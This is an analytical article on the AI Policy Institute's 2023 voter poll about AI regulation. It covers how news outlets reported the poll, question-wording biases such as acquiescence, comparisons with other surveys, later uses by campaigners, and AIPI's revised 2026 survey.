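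The Hill followed the same day and led with general concern about AI. It reported that 62% of voters were mostly or somewhat concerned about the growth of AI, 21% were mostly or somewhat excited and 16% were "totally neutral". It described AIPI as a think tank "aimed at measuring public opinion on AI" and providing policy expertise, but did not mention its plan to pressure lawmakers. The Washington Examiner also led with concern and did not mention AIPI's position on AI.

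None of the three outlets printed the wording of the questions, and only The Hill gave the margin of error. All three quoted Colson, who represented the poll's sponsor, saying that Americans were "wary about the next stages of AI", and none quoted anyone else.

For context, Axios cited a KPMG study that found only 49% of Americans were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, and a finding by the public relations firm Edelman that Americans still viewed technology favorably on balance. But Axios also called AIPI's poll an example of "slowly eroding trust in tech companies", which a first poll can't show because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

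Some news outlets slightly reworded the poll's answers. Axios wrote that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% "don't". The Hill reported that another 30% were unsure, so 44% in total did not express support. The Washington Examiner wrote that 7% thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, but those voters had chosen "not at all likely".

### Later reports and reactions

Six days after the launch, Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* (2023) reported that only 18% of respondents would trust technology leaders to control AI. That number appears to be 100% minus the 82% who agreed that executives could not be trusted. According to AI Impacts, 13% disagreed, so about 5% gave neither answer.

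DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) cautioned that most participants were white and had no college degree. This is also true of American voters in general, so it is not a flaw in the sample. The article also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic (it mistakenly called him the chief executive), who said the results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion".

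AIPI's poll could not by itself show that elites and the public disagreed, because it did not interview any elites. Pew later surveyed both the public and AI experts and found their views on regulation were close. *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites Pew's results from April 2025, in which 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. However, AI experts are not technology executives or politicians, and Clark may have meant opinion about the pace of AI, where the gap could be larger.

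In an article for Vox, Sigal Samuel covered the public's distrust and interviewed Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of large technology companies. In an extract the institute published as *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, West called the distrust unsurprising after a decade of "tech-enabled crises". She also criticized OpenAI for asking for regulation only of artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, since that would exempt everything it already sold.

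West wanted rules for products already in use, whereas AIPI wanted different laws because its focus on catastrophe made the most powerful future systems its main concern. A voter who distrusted executives could have agreed with either, and AIPI's question did not distinguish between the two views.

In September, POLITICO's *AI vs. public opinion* (Schreckinger, 2023) gave the plainest description of the poll's sponsor, saying AIPI was founded "to push the government to check the grandest ambitions of AI companies". It reviewed eight polls from the previous month, including AIPI's, and showed that pollsters without AIPI's aims had also found unease about AI. This gave readers a better basis for judging the numbers than the launch coverage had.

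### Do voters distrust the companies?

Axios led with the result that 82% of respondents agreed with the statement "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" (13% disagreed). Like the 62% result on stopping or slowing AI, this one is vulnerable to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less thought than objecting. Pollsters can check for this bias by showing half the sample the opposite statement, in this case that executives *can* be trusted.

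If 20% of voters would have agreed with any statement, this acquiescence would have made the 82% figure too high, but a majority would still have distrusted the executives. Without those voters, 62 of the remaining 80 in every hundred agreed, or about 78%. If the automatic agreers had the same views as everyone else, the true level of distrust would also be about 78%. In the worst case for AIPI, all of them trusted the executives, and the true level would be 62%.

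An Ipsos poll from June 2023 supports AIPI's result. According to AI Impacts, 15% of Ipsos's respondents trusted "the groups and companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly" and 83% did not. If Ipsos asked respondents to agree or disagree with a statement, people's tendency to agree would have raised the trust figure, yet distrust was as high as in AIPI's poll. Schreckinger reported that a Gallup survey in May also found that four in five Americans had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

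But another Ipsos poll, dated three days after AIPI finished its fieldwork, found more trust in AI companies. The White House had just announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, and Ipsos asked people whether they trusted the companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly. 48% agreed and 42% disagreed. It is easier to trust companies to keep a specific promise than to regulate themselves in general, and respondents were also asked about a series of attractive commitments, which may have made the companies look better. Still, trust rose by more than 30 points between the two Ipsos polls, about five weeks apart, so opinions of the companies were evidently less fixed than a figure of 82% suggests.

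Axios wrote that voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation, citing the 82% who agreed that executives could not be trusted. Distrust of executives does not imply a preference for government, however, and AIPI had asked about that choice directly. After reading brief arguments, 57% preferred government regulation and 18% preferred industry self-regulation. At least 25% of the sample therefore agreed that executives could not be trusted but did not choose government regulation.

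Many of them may have distrusted both. In Ipsos' June poll, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, so at least 55% trusted neither the government nor the companies. Fox News had found a similar combination in April, when 76% of registered voters said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but 59% had little or no confidence that it could do so properly. People can want the government to regulate AI even if they doubt that it will do so well.

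### Support for a federal agency

In six polls in 2023, pollsters asked about a government body for AI. Three of the pollsters compared the body to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The table uses AI Impacts' figures, and "Neither" is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Poll | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Federal agency, similar to the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% |
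| Public First, March | New agency, similar to the FDA | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Data for Progress, March | Dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Federal agency, similar to the FDA | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Ipsos, April | Oversight body dedicated to AI | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| AIPI, July | Federal agency regulating the use of AI | 56% | 14% | 30% |

The 56% support for an agency in AIPI's poll is among the lowest figures in the table, so there is no sign that AIPI inflated it. The result looks like a consensus because opposition was low. Monmouth found almost the same support but nearly three times as much opposition. Among people who took a side, 80% supported an agency in AIPI's poll and 57% did in Monmouth's.

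Monmouth interviewed people by phone, where pollsters often don't read out "unsure" as an option, while AIPI's respondents could see their choices on a screen. Some of AIPI's undecided voters might have opposed an agency if an interviewer had pressed them. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) suggests that not all of them would have. In that Rethink Priorities survey, only 9% took neither side, and opposition was still just 21%. Monmouth also asked in January, before GPT-4 and the open letter, so opinion may have changed between the two polls.

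Support was much lower when an agency was one option among several. In an August poll by Axios and Morning Consult, which Schreckinger also covered, a quarter of Americans wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI and 14% wanted to leave regulation to the private sector. AIPI had not specified that the agency would be new, so a voter who wanted an existing agency to regulate AI could have supported its proposal. The 56% support for AIPI's proposal is good evidence that most voters accepted federal oversight in principle, but little evidence of who they thought should carry it out.

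### Use by researchers and campaigners

AI Impacts included AIPI's poll in a list of 45 surveys it considered "high-quality", though it labeled AIPI a pro-caution advocacy organization. It gave milder warnings about some of the other groups, noting that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda" and that the last two might decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. If a group publishes only the surveys that help its case, the published set will be misleading even if each survey is sound and neutrally worded.

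Stein-Perlman was also selective with AIPI's numbers. His September 2023 summary of public opinion for AI Impacts listed three of the slowdown results, each with its own opposition figure, and did not repeat the mismatched 72% to 8% from the launch release. Using other polls too, he concluded that most people preferred slowing AI to accelerating it, and that most supported a pause on some AI development "but not a ban on AI". Readers could not have learned the last point from the launch release alone.

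The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* repeated the poll's 72% figure for slowing AI, but described it as a finding about "Americans" rather than voters. It presented the figure to policymakers alongside its own finding that 49% thought AI development was "too fast". Both findings point in the same direction, but the 23-point gap between them matters at least as much to a policymaker who wants to know whether a majority supports a slowdown.

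Campaigners were still using the poll almost three years later. Public Citizen's April 2026 polling memo cited it under the heading "By a 6-1 Margin, Americans Reject Tech Industry Self-Regulation of AI Risks". The ratio fits the 82% to 13% result on executives, although the memo does not give the 13%. When AIPI asked voters to choose between government regulation and self-regulation, they favored government regulation by 57% to 18%, or about three to one. That question is much closer to the heading, and Public Citizen could have cited it and still claimed a large majority.

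The July 2023 poll was also too old to show what people thought in 2026, when Public Citizen cited it in a memo as evidence that the public "continues to distrust AI". The memo dated the poll correctly, and several newer polls in it do support the claim.

### Whether voters cared enough to act on it

AIPI had told politicians that voters' views gave them an incentive to act on AI. Whenever it made that argument, it conceded in the next sentence that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". It did so, for example, in *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* in August and *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* in September.

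The concession weakens the argument more than AIPI acknowledged. A popular position gains a politician votes only if it changes which candidate some voters choose. A voter who wants AI to slow down but always votes on the cost of living counts toward the 72%, even though a candidate would not lose her vote by ignoring AI.

According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue in 2023, based on Gallup's regular question about the most important problem. That is a demanding test because respondents have to name an issue unprompted, but AI also ranked low when pollsters named it. When Public First listed seven possible dangers over the next 50 years, AI came sixth for worry and last for the risk of a breakdown in civilization.

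AI looks far more pressing when polls ask about it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said very urgent. AIPI tried to connect the issue to votes in January 2024, when, according to Public Citizen, 76% of voters said they would prefer a local candidate who supported regulating AI because of its risks. Neither question made people weigh AI against other issues, and voters can consider many issues urgent but base their vote on only one.

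The online magazine The Argument did make voters choose among issues in its poll of May and June 2026. Only 6% put AI among their top two, although 27% thought it was likely to cause human extinction. Even if all of the 6% came from that 27%, another 21% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Some of them may have thought nothing could be done, or expected extinction to happen long after the next election. Others may have picked "likely" without much conviction, in which case the 27% overstates how many people believed it.

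AIPI's explanation in 2023, that AI tools had not yet had much effect, implies that the issue would matter more to voters as the effects grew. The 6% who named AI among their top two issues may be an increase on Gallup's result, but the questions are too different to tell. Either way, AI was still a minor voting issue in mid-2026, after three years of rapid progress.

Few people choose a candidate based on AI policy, so politicians who support regulation have little to fear from the minority who oppose it. The 2023 results therefore suggest that lawmakers could have regulated AI without losing many votes. They are much weaker evidence that voters would punish lawmakers who did nothing.

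### AIPI's 2026 survey and the dispute over sponsored polls

AIPI continued to give results to a single outlet first. Time had exclusive access to its June 2024 poll on competition with China and wrote of a "startling level of bipartisan consensus". But by June 2026 AIPI had changed how it asked its questions and how much it published about them.

AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters that month, using opt-in panels supplied by Cint Exchange instead of YouGov's. It included attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who answer without reading, and gave less weight to anyone who failed them. It published the full wording. Most of the policy questions were choices between two positions, each paired with what AIPI considered the strongest objection to it.

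The main improvement was the addition of a moderate option. In 2023, AIPI had asked voters whether to slow down or speed up AI. In 2026, it asked them to compare mandatory safety standards with no regulation and with a ban on more powerful systems. Voters preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In 2023, voters had preferred government regulation to self-regulation by a similar margin, 57% to 18%, though AIPI had since changed both the wording and the panel.

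Some of the alternatives were still weak. The option of no regulation placed all responsibility on the people who use AI, which few opponents of new AI laws would propose. They would more likely argue that existing laws are enough, or that strict rules would favor the largest companies. The standards, however, were explicitly aimed at preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. The 66% to 21% result is more informative than the 78% to 8% result because AI's critics do advocate a ban.

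The 2026 survey also suggests how much the agree-or-disagree format may have contributed to the 2023 results. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, using forced choices and support-or-oppose questions, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Agreement was higher, from 82% to 86%, on three agree-or-disagree statements about human control. The difference in content may also explain the gap, since a guaranteed off switch may be more popular than oversight. AIPI wrote that the size of the majority for oversight "depends on the question", which it had not said about its 2023 results.

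By March 2026, polls about AI had become a subject of political dispute. That month the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, published *Polling as Propaganda*, which attacked a survey by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research. The paper called the survey a messaging document for the Democratic Party and objected to how Blue Rose had written the questions, chosen its headline and used the results.

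ITIF first complained about false choices. Blue Rose had asked people to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. AIPI's choice between slowing down and speeding up also left out a reasonable answer, keeping the current pace. But its two options were direct opposites, and neither made the other side sound greedy.

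The complaint about loaded language is harder to apply to AIPI. Blue Rose described an economy "already rigged for the elite" and reported that 64% agreed. AIPI's statement about executives was also one-sided, but it expressed a single opinion without blaming anyone. Before several other questions, AIPI showed voters short arguments for the options. This is fairer than arguing for only one option, provided the arguments were equally strong.

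ITIF also accused Blue Rose of leading with the finding that 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and burying a nearly even split between optimism and pessimism about AI's future (44% to 41%). This objection fits the 2023 poll best. AIPI's first release included the 82% on executives instead of the 57% who preferred government regulation. It also led with the 72% for slowing down, while the 49% for an enforced pause was not released until two days later. But ITIF was also being selective in preferring the optimism question. People's views on where AI may lead are as much a part of public opinion as their general mood about it, though ITIF dismissed the superintelligence question as a "science-fiction hypothetical".

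The most serious charges do not apply to AIPI. Blue Rose showed people a script for a political advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then measured how well it moved them toward Democratic candidates. ITIF said the 75% figure had no credible basis. AI Impacts' record of the 2023 questions contains nothing similar, and AIPI was trying to win over both parties.
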